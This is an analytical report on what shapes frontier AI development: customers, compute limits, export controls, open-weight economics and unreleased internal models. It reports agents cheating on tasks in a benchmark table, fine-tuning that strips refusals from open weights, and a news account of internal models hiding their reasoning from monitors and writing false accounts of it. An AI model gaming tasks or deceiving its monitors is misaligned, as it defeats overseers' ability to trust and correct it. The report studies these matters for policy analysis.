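Another problem with using convergence as evidence against the influence of customers is that customer demand can itself cause convergence. Once Anthropic's revenue showed how much businesses would pay for coding, OpenAI and Google had good reason to invest in it too, as the theory of directed technical change predicts. Similar models could therefore mean either that the technology has only one natural path or that developers are pursuing the same revenue. If developers are pursuing the same revenue, a government could change what they build by changing what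 is profitable, for example through taxes or its own purchases. It could do little if the technology has only one natural path.

### Gray Swan's cheating tests

Models with similar abilities can behave very differently. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on their tasks, using 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
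|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences at the top are smaller than they look. If all 25 scenarios count equally, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. Fable's result could come almost entirely from a single scenario, while Grok's score of 50.9% requires cheating in at least 13.

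Differences between the companies' customers don't clearly explain these results. Businesses that pay for finished work lose money when the work is fake, so someone might have predicted that Anthropic's models would cheat least. OpenAI's model cheated less, despite the company's roots in a consumer chatbot. OpenAI now sells to businesses too, but if that accounts for its result, the same reasoning could have explained either outcome and so isn't much use.

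Google's two models are a bigger difficulty because they have the same owner and many of the same customers but are 54.8 percentage points apart. That is almost as large as the 62-point gap between the best and worst models from all the companies. Gemini 4 Neon behaves much more like OpenAI's and Anthropic's models than like Google's other model, 3.8 Flash.

Flash belongs to an older generation and to Google's line of fast, cheap models, and either fact might explain its score. Customers could still have influenced the score if Google spends less on training models for buyers who care mainly about cost. Gray Swan's results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, because they measure how finished models behave in scenarios that Gray Swan chose and include no information about how developers trained the models or what their customers asked for.

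Adding more models from the same five companies wouldn't help much either, because companies choose their customers. Anthropic's founders had strong views about safety when they left OpenAI. Those views could have led them both to sell to businesses and to train Claude more carefully. Anthropic's customer base and Claude's behaviour would then be correlated even if neither affected the other.

A better test would follow one developer while its customers change. OpenAI is moving from consumers towards businesses, but its models should come to resemble Anthropic's whether customers shape what gets built or all developers are converging anyway. Meta would be more informative, because if it keeps making its money from advertising and its models still become as good as Anthropic's at writing code and doing research, then who pays can't matter very much.

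## How do compute, money and talent limit what a developer can attempt?

A developer can only build what it has the chips, money and people for. Chinese developers are the best test of how much these limits matter, because American export controls have restricted their access to advanced chips since October 2022. They still release models within months of the leading American ones.

### Training, experiments and customers

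A developer uses compute to train the models it releases, to run experiments, and to answer customers' requests, which the industry calls inference. Experiments include running small trials, generating artificial training data, and training models it never releases.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and about $2 billion on inference compute. Only about $500 million of the research and development spending went to the training runs that produced released models. The largest of these models was probably GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, that training would have cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion.

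These figures are rough. They come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. The documents also spread the cost of research computing over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. If the phrase meant three, research and development would have cost $6 billion.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their accounts when they went public in January 2026.

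| Developer | R&D compute in about a year | Share for final training runs | Cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

If most of the cost is finding out what works, a follower that already knows can skip much of that cost and spend a larger share of its money on final runs. MiniMax fits this explanation, and according to Anthropic, it also collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to 12.2% without its video models, so three companies are too few to tell whether the explanation is right.

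By 2025 OpenAI was dividing its compute about equally between research and customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Half of the 2025 total would be a little over $8 billion, close to the $9 billion OpenAI had projected for research and development.

### Selling today's model or building the next

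There is a theoretical reason to expect developers to split their compute spending roughly equally between training and inference. A developer can often get the same quality of answer either by training a model for longer or by letting it work longer on each request. Suppose that ten times as much training cuts the cost of inference tenfold. A developer that spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could then spend 10 on each and reduce its total cost from 101 to 20. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* concludes from examples like this that spending the same on both is generally cheapest. The cheapest split depends on how much extra training it takes to reduce inference costs. If about three times as much training were enough to cut them tenfold, the developer would minimize its total cost by spending twice as much on training as on inference.

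That calculation assumes the developer can buy as much compute as it wants. A developer that can't has to choose between serving customers and doing research. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, half serving customers and half doing research. If demand rises by 40% and it serves everyone, research is left with 30,000 chips, and a project that would have taken six months takes ten. If it turns customers away, it loses the revenue that would have paid for more chips, and the customers may not come back.

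A rich developer can buy its way out, as Anthropic did when it rented expensive compute at short notice in the third quarter of 2026. Money doesn't remove the pressure of time, though. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because a larger run would have taken longer and the market wouldn't wait. (This refers to the final run. Counting experiments, GPT-5 probably took more.)

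Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips but face a similar choice when dividing them among their AI laboratories, their other products and, in Google's case, the customers who rent its chips. Google can't use a chip for Gemini while Anthropic is renting it.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Researchers compare computing capacity in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100 chips that would do the same work. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI was using 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. Epoch's range for Google DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million, so Google DeepMind may have been using more than OpenAI.

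No Chinese developer publishes comparable figures, but a data centre is hard to hide from a satellite. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips:

1. They identified the cooling equipment on the roofs, which limits how much heat, and therefore how much computing, a building can handle. Four buildings had enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
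2. They looked for signs of use, such as water vapour over a cooling tower and blurred fan blades. Three of the four buildings were running.
3. From Huawei's chip sales over time, they worked out which chips were probably inside, namely about 105,000 of the Ascend 910C and 8,000 of an older type.
4. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger site. Horinger's capacity could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Horinger is still about the size of the cluster that trained GPT-4.5 in 2024. A developer with sole use of the site could attempt a training run on that scale, but Huawei probably shares it among many users.

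In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang puts American computing capacity at about seven times China's. The gap in chip production is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much computing capacity as Huawei, and figures that Feith gave Congress in June 2026 put Huawei's production at 1% to 2% of America's. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips, so China has more compute than its own factories could supply. They prefer Nvidia's chips partly because Huawei's software has more bugs and worse documentation.

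Huawei can't easily catch up with Nvidia by solving one problem, because the fast memory its chips need is scarce and the chips also do less work with each gigabyte of it. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China's total number of chips matters less than it seems, because China needs only enough chips in one place to match a leading training run. Its benchmark was xAI's cluster of about 100,000 chips in Memphis. Colossus 2 is now more than ten times that size, so the argument holds only if China concentrates its chips much more than it has at Horinger. Having only enough chips for one run would also leave little compute for experiments, which take most of the research compute at every developer in the table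 above.

### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese developers have rented time in data centres abroad to use Nvidia chips without importing them. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

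"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation, added up across all the chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or 2% of the smallest cluster that might have trained GPT-4.5. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one, so a Chinese developer can't get around the limit by renting 700 chips in each of fifty linked buildings. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Those that don't get one risk restrictions on their future chip purchases, a risk most of them can't take.

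Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the company, that Moonshot thinks this interval could grow to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. With a year between releases, the newest Kimi model would be six months old on average instead of three. This would add about three months to Moonshot's lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier when released as before.

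This is a worst-case forecast from unnamed sources, and nobody has yet seen the rule's effects. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. The rule didn't start the model's delay, which one source partly blamed on the safeguards American developers use against distillation, but the new restrictions could push the release into 2027.

### Three ways to save compute

Chinese developers are known for getting good results from few chips. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million at ordinary rental prices. DeepSeek said this figure excluded earlier experiments. If final runs made up 12% of its research computing, as they did at Z.ai, the full cost was closer to $45 million, still under 1% of what OpenAI spent on research computing that year.

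V3 was cheap partly because it uses a technique called mixture of experts. An ordinary model uses every parameter to process every token. V3 divides most of its parameters into groups called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it does about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary model of the same size. It still needs as much memory to store its parameters, because the chips have to hold every expert in case the router chooses it.

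Sparse attention reduces the computation needed to process long texts. A model normally compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text of *n* tokens requires about *n*²/2 comparisons, or 5 billion for a text of 100,000 tokens. In 2025 DeepSeek released a model that first scans the earlier tokens quickly and crudely, then fully compares each token with only the 2,048 ranked most relevant. That takes about 200 million full comparisons, roughly 24 times fewer. The actual saving is smaller because the scan still covers the whole text, and the model can miss a relevant token if the scan ranks it too low.

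Developers also save memory by storing a model's parameters less precisely. A trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which fills 25 H100s. At 4 bits they take up 500 gigabytes and fit on seven. This rounding makes a model somewhat worse. Still, Chan, who testified to Congress in April 2026, says Moonshot built 4-bit numbers into its Kimi K2 Thinking model from the start, which made it much cheaper to run.

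### Did scarcity cause these techniques?

The basic ideas are older than the export controls, and most came from people with plenty of chips. Researchers proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, and Google used them in a language model with over a trillion parameters in 2021. OpenAI published a form of sparse attention in 2019. American developers still use these methods. The open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 use a mixture of experts and 4-bit numbers, and Chan notes that American laboratories and chipmakers are working together on 4-bit formats.

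A shortage of chips may give a developer more reason to look for savings, even though a bigger spender would save more money. If OpenAI could cut its $50 billion compute bill by 10%, it would save $5 billion a year. The same cut would have saved Z.ai about $22 million. But OpenAI can also buy more chips, while a Chinese developer may be unable to get them at any price, so a saving can determine whether it trains a model at all. This applies John Hicks's argument about expensive labour to chips. Chan thinks efficiency is a much more central part of research in China, "largely out of necessity".

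The clearest example of scarcity shaping DeepSeek's work is the code it wrote to train V3. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips to comply with the export controls of the time. Its engineers wrote unusually low-level code to keep the chips busy while data moved over those connections. A developer with ordinary H100s would have had much less reason to do that work.

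A shortage of compute can also hold efficiency back, because developers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods. So the shortage probably affected which methods Chinese developers worked on hardest, and how far they refined them, more than it produced new ones. Testing this properly would require data on how much effort Chinese and American developers each put into efficiency before and after 2022, which neither group publishes.

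### Capital and rivals' chips

By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors, according to Mowshowitz. That is a thousand times what MiniMax spent on research computing in a year. The money gives Anthropic access to compute, but, like OpenAI, it rents nearly all its chips from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, several of which sell competing models.

Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX, and at the full rate the rent would be $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX can cancel with 90 days' notice, so if it did so at the start of a training run as long as GPT-4.5's, it could probably take back the chips before the run finished. SpaceX has little reason to cancel while Grok earns far less than the rent would, but it might if Grok became a serious competitor. Forlini (2026) reports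 in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic now plans to set up its own data centres.

A developer with enough money can still expand quickly by outbidding other users. The five American developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when the world had around 20 million by Epoch AI's tentative estimate. The rest did other work, such as ranking posts and adverts. Once frontier developers have outbid other users for most of that capacity, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world builds chips and data centres.

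### What universities and nonprofits can't attempt

In 2024 Princeton announced a cluster of 300 H100s for its AI researchers, which was large for a university. The lowest estimate for GPT-4.5's training run is 40,000 chips for 90 days. The same run would have taken Princeton's cluster 33 years.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised about $130 million from donors, roughly the lowest estimate of that one training run's cost. In 2019 it set up a company that could take money from investors, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing.

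University researchers can still invent methods that the largest developers adopt. FlashAttention, a way of arranging attention calculations so that chips spend less time moving data, came from Stanford in 2022 and spread throughout the industry. Researchers can also study models that others release for download. But they can't find out for themselves whether an idea that works on a small model still works on one a thousand times larger, or how different training would have changed a frontier model's behaviour. They rely on developers to run those experiments, and developers decide which are worth the compute.

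### Researchers who change employers

Compute also attracts researchers. Wang writes that many Chinese researchers move to the United States for higher pay and because they can use far more compute. Researchers also move between American developers. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI.

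It is hard to show that AI researchers take methods with them when they change companies. The best evidence comes from an older industry, semiconductors, where patents can be used to trace how knowledge spreads. In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu followed engineers who left American semiconductor companies for foreign ones, and checked whether the new employers' patents then built on the old employers' inventions. Knowledge was more likely to spread when the engineers were experts in something the new employer didn't already do well. If AI is similar, developers gain most from hiring in areas where they have fallen behind, and little from hiring people whose former employers used the same methods.

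Methods also spread without anyone changing jobs. DeepSeek released its reasoning model four months after OpenAI previewed o1. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China. DeepSeek could see that o1 worked, and it had years of published research to build on.

Developers evidently think departing staff know something valuable. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, but British courts can enforce them, and Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some of its British staff to stay away from rivals for up to a year. Most leads in AI last only months, so much of what these employees know will be out of date by the time they start their next job.

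## How does openness or secrecy change the direction of development?

Google DeepMind reportedly pays some departing researchers not to work for rivals, but Google also published the transformer, the design those rivals build on. Most developers share some of what they know and keep the rest secret. Their choices affect who else can build advanced AI and who helps decide what it is for.

### Four kinds of openness

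| What a developer shares | What outsiders can do with it | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Research methods and results | Build their own version, if they have the compute | No |
| A model's weights (its trained parameters) | Run, study and change the model on their own computers | No |
| Access to a model, usually for a fee | Use it on the developer's computers, under the developer's rules | Yes |
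| Information about risks and internal use | Prepare for what is coming, or object to it | No, but it can stop publishing more |

A company can be open in one way and closed in another. Anthropic sells access to Claude and has let outside evaluators into the company, but it doesn't release Claude's weights. Even a very open laboratory could go further, for example by keeping webcams always on so that outsiders could follow its meetings, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017).

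### Why a company would give a model away

Giving away a frontier model, which can cost billions of dollars to develop, can make business sense for a company that sells something people need alongside the model. Suppose a customer spends $100 a month on AI, with $60 going to a developer for its model and $40 to a cloud company for computing. If the cloud company releases an equally good model for free, each task costs 60% less. With a price elasticity of one, the customer runs 2.5 times as many tasks and still spends $100, but all of it now goes to the cloud company.

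Alibaba is roughly in the cloud company's position, since it sells computing and also develops the Qwen models. Free models also attract programmers, whose work makes the models more useful to everyone else. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which adoption leads to improvements and then to further adoption. By March 2026 people had made over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, more than of any other model family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A company whose model becomes the standard starting point has some influence over what others build, even if they never pay it.

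DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund and had no cloud business to promote, gained mostly a reputation from openness. After it released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, Nvidia suffered the biggest one-day loss in US stock market history, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. A reputation helps with hiring, because researchers like to work where they can publish. Bostrom expects the chance to publish to matter most to the best young researchers, who gain the most from showing what they can do.

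Moonshot is a start-up that needs revenue, so openness is riskier for it. Releasing Kimi's weights brought in users who might never have tried a little-known Chinese service. But other companies can host Kimi and sell access to it, so Moonshot has to compete with them to sell its own model.

That competition is also the main commercial reason to stop releasing weights. Suppose that releasing them would cost a developer 80% of its profit from selling access, but bring in $400 million a year of other benefits. A developer that earns $100 million from access would gain $320 million overall, while one that earns $2 billion would lose $1.2 billion. With these invented numbers, a developer should stop releasing weights once its profit from access passes $500 million. Openness therefore costs the least for companies that are behind, and we should expect some of them to become less open as they catch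 up.

### Meta's path from Llama to Muse

Meta was the best-known American company to release its models' weights. It made its money from advertising, so it was better off with cheap AI from many suppliers than dependent on one rival's model. From 2023, most businesses could use its Llama models for free, subject to licence conditions. In his 2025 essay on personal superintelligence, Zuckerberg warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

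Batycka's *Why Meta's Muse Spark ditched open-source AI* describes Muse Spark as Meta's first fully closed model. Since then, Meta has released some weights and withheld others.

| Model | Released | Can anyone download it? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 3 and 4 | 2023 to 2025 | Yes, with conditions |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | No |
| Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal agents | 2026 | Yes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | No |
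| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | October 12, 2026 | No |
| Muse Spark Open | October 15, 2026 | Yes, with conditions |
| Muse Ember | November 9, 2026 | No |

When Muse Spark 1.3 came out, Meta wouldn't say whether it would ever release the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Six weeks later it released Muse Spark Open, which Lambert thinks is probably the older Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training (2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). If so, Meta now gives away an earlier model while selling its latest ones.

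Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as reasons to keep Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). Security is a less convincing reason for keeping Muse Ember closed. According to TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026), Ember is Meta's smallest Muse model and, by Meta's own figures, scores a point below Muse Spark 1.3 on a general intelligence index. Its main attraction is its price, which other hosts could undercut if they had the weights.

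Meta also learns less from a model that people run on their own computers, because it can't collect their prompts and the model's answers. It charges much less for Muse Spark 1.2 if customers let it train on that data, according to Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*.

"Open" doesn't mean unrestricted either. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions only "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". Lambert read the licence and found these conditions:

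1. Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse".
2. A company with revenue above $20 million a month, counting its whole business, needs a separate agreement with Meta to deploy it.
3. Users must follow a policy on acceptable uses, so the model isn't open source in the strict sense.
4. The terms also cover derivatives and the model's outputs, which makes it legally unclear whether anyone can train another model on them.

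The licence allows internal research and applications. Lambert expects many users to ignore its other terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. The revenue limit is aimed at larger companies rather than hobbyists or small start-ups. Other developers of open models have adopted similar limits so that they can claim a share of what hosting companies earn. This compromise between giving a model away and selling it fits the arithmetic above, because small customers help spread the model while large ones pay for it.

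### Bostrom's case for and against openness

Bostrom wrote his paper when AI companies published most of their research and OpenAI had just named itself for openness. He expected openness to do good in the short term, because more people could use software that costs almost nothing to copy. He was less sure about the medium term, because companies might invest less in ideas that rivals could copy immediately.

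His main concern was the period just before superintelligence. The argument goes like this:

1. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mostly in compute and data, so more of them will be close to the frontier.
2. Suppose the leader finishes a powerful system but needs another six months to make it controllable. If rivals are less than six months behind, it can't take that time without losing its lead.
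3. The leader also can't accept a safety measure that makes its system much slower than its rivals' systems.
4. The more developers there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without the safety work.

In the same period, openness can also benefit society by giving many developers advanced AI, which makes it harder for one company or a small group to keep the gains and decide everyone's future. Sharing can also make losing the race less painful, which gives developers less reason to rush. In a race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the winner's caution in a close race equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, meaning how much they mind losing to each other. Openness that halves the lead therefore halves the winner's caution if enmity stays the same, but if enmity also halves, caution doesn't change.

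Bostrom thinks that sharing safety techniques is clearly good and sharing goals and plans is generally good, but that sharing source code, scientific methods and perhaps information about capabilities could be harmful in the late stages of development. A developer could start open and close later, but then nobody could rely on its openness as a promise to share the benefits.

### What has happened to leads and prices

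Leads are short, as Bostrom feared. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Mahmood estimated that China's frontier AI was about seven months behind America's. Since most Chinese developers release their weights, this gap is also a rough measure of how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

The gap can be smaller for particular skills. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) describe a September test by an American developer in which the newest open-weight model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders about five months to prepare, slightly less time than the safety work takes in Bostrom's example.

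It is much less clear that open weights made the leads short. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep the weights of their best models secret, yet they are closer to one another than to the Chinese developers. If an American leader paused for six months, a closed rival would overtake it first. US agencies believe that six leading Chinese developers copied abilities from American models on an industrial scale by collecting the models' answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). If so, selling access has also helped followers catch up, so a developer that keeps its weights secret but sells access to everyone is less closed than it seems.

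The lag may also grow again. By mid-October, neither Moonshot nor Z.ai had followed up the flagship models they released in July and August, and tighter export controls could slow them further. Lambert estimates that Muse Spark Open and a model from the start-up Reflection roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open-weight models.

Bostrom's prediction about prices has partly held up. Seven platforms offered Muse Spark Open on the day Meta released it, and none of them has to recover the cost of training it, so competition should push the price towards the cost of running it. But the prices of closed models have also fallen quickly. Muse Ember costs $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for Muse Spark 1.3, which scored almost the same two months earlier. Chinese prices are also hard to interpret because, according to the House committees' report, developers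 there run heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing, so some of the apparent benefit of openness may come from subsidies.

Of the benefits people hoped sharing would bring, goodwill has materialized least. Chinese developers have given American companies valuable models for free, and the chairmen of two House committees responded by proposing to keep those models out of federal work.

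### American companies that use Chinese models

The chairmen, both Republicans, published their report on November 20, 2026, after a seven-month investigation of three companies.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day (IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026)). Airbnb's chief executive called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on Moonshot's Kimi. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised Kimi in Composer 2. DoorDash deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

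According to the report, Chinese models also made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models, and the highest American model in the ranking the committees used came tenth. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the reasons the committees found for choosing Chinese models: they are cheap, they are easy to customise and they work well.

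These figures show that many companies use Chinese models, but not how much they depend on them. One download might serve millions of customers or never be used. DoorDash counted a model family if it had spent at least $5,000 running it, so 25 families could have cost as little as $125,000 in total, a trivial amount for a company of its size. Spending can also understate use, because Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing.

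The chairmen compare the trend with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to remove. DoorDash's answers suggest that most models would be easier to replace. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of the others almost immediately. A company can also keep using a model it has already downloaded, even if the developer changes the terms for later ones. Finding the models is harder, because a business that buys a product like Cursor may not know which model is inside. The chairmen want suppliers to provide an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models in their products.

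China's state-run *Global Times* takes the opposite view. Its article *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes Chinese industry experts who call the investigation politically motivated and warn that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. That warning is self-interested but plausible, because companies chose these models largely to save money.

Muse Spark Open is an American alternative, but its licence would require large companies like Airbnb and DoorDash to negotiate with Meta before using it in a product. Meta might still win some of them over, because Lambert has found that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and quality.

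Open weights have given these companies a modest influence on the direction of AI. Airbnb could adapt a model to its own support cases, and Anysphere could turn a general model into a programming product, without asking the original developer to change anything. The original developer still made the expensive decisions about what to train the model on. Any flaw in the original model can also spread to the models people build from it. One such flaw, found by independent researchers, is that some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions politically sensitive topics. Bostrom makes this point about shared flaws when he argues that openness may make AI systems more alike and more likely to fail in the same way.

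### Scrutiny, power and the problem of recall

One argument for releasing weights is that outsiders can test an open-weight model as often as they like, look inside it, and know that the developer hasn't changed it between tests. Bostrom thinks safety work benefits especially from outsiders, because developers get plenty of feedback about whether a system works but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety.

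Open weights also limit the power of the leading companies. If a developer raises its prices, changes its model's behaviour or refuses a customer, the customer can run an open-weight model instead. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of leaving advanced AI, and the choice of its values, to a small group. This argument for openness is weaker than it was in 2016, because the most capable models now need so much compute to train that few users of an open-weight model could train its successor.

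The case against openness is that bad actors get the same independence. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The House report cites a test on Z.ai's model in which about $4,400 of computing reduced the refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and recommends running it with safeguards, but an attacker can leave the safeguards out. If the safety training is as cheap to undo as Z.ai's, it will deter little beyond casual misuse.

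Misuse is also harder to monitor when a model's weights are public. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, which take up 816 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, so it fits on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. People can run such a model without anyone else knowing what it is doing. OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but no developer can recall weights that people have already copied.

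Some of the harm has already happened. In September and October 2026, several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches. According to public reports that the House committees cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. We can't infer from these breaches how many attacks open weights enable overall, since the attacker might have succeeded with a closed model, and banks can use the same free models to look for weaknesses in their own systems. But a company selling access to a closed model could at least have cut the attacker off.

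The arguments for and against releasing a model's weights both depend on how capable the model is. For a customer-service assistant, cheap access matters much more than the risk of misuse. For a model that can attack a bank by itself, one irreversible mistake could outweigh years of lower prices. So it is reasonable to support releasing the weights of most models but not the strongest ones, though there is no agreed test for where to draw the line.

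### Models that only their developers use

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be safely released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described the models as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They said some models had learned to hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them or to write a false account of it.

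Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The companies could also keep future frontier models internal and sell only narrower products built with them. Neither has announced such a plan, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company. It added that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

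Most of the sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check how widely their colleagues share these fears. Outsiders can more easily confirm that much stronger internal models exist. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Anthropic's warning about internal models is also well founded, because unreleased models were behind the hack of Hugging Face and some of the industry's other worst safety incidents.

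A developer could have commercial reasons to keep even a safe model to itself. Suppose $1 billion of compute could either serve customers and bring in $2 billion, or speed up research enough to bring all the developer's future growth forward by one month. For a company with Anthropic's $68 billion of annualised revenue, growing 33% a year, that month would initially add about $1.6 billion in revenue a year, or about $800 million after paying for the compute to serve the extra customers. Internal use would earn less than selling in the first year, but its total earnings would overtake those from selling in just under two years, provided that rivals didn't catch up in the meantime.

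If developers kept their most advanced models for internal use, customers would have less influence over them. A bank can ask for a model that explains its decisions, or take its business elsewhere, only if someone is selling the model. The main users of an internal model are the developer's own researchers, who want help building the next one. Revenue would still matter because it pays for the compute, but it would come from weaker models and reveal little about what the strongest were for.

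Secrecy would change both sides of Bostrom's argument as well. A developer that keeps its best model internal is harder to copy, so its lead should last longer and give it more time to be careful. It would also have abilities that nobody else has, not even the governments meant to oversee it. A longer lead would make the world safer only if the developer used it for safety work. It could just as easily use the lead to get further ahead, and several employees told Axios that they fear executives will put profits first.

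Outsiders would need the fourth kind of openness, disclosure of risks and internal use, to tell the difference. The public can't test an unreleased model, and the usual signs of progress, such as prices and benchmark scores, would describe older technology. The US government has a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, which it has refused to publish, but a company that never releases a model might never reach that review. Embedded evaluators can see more, but when METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.
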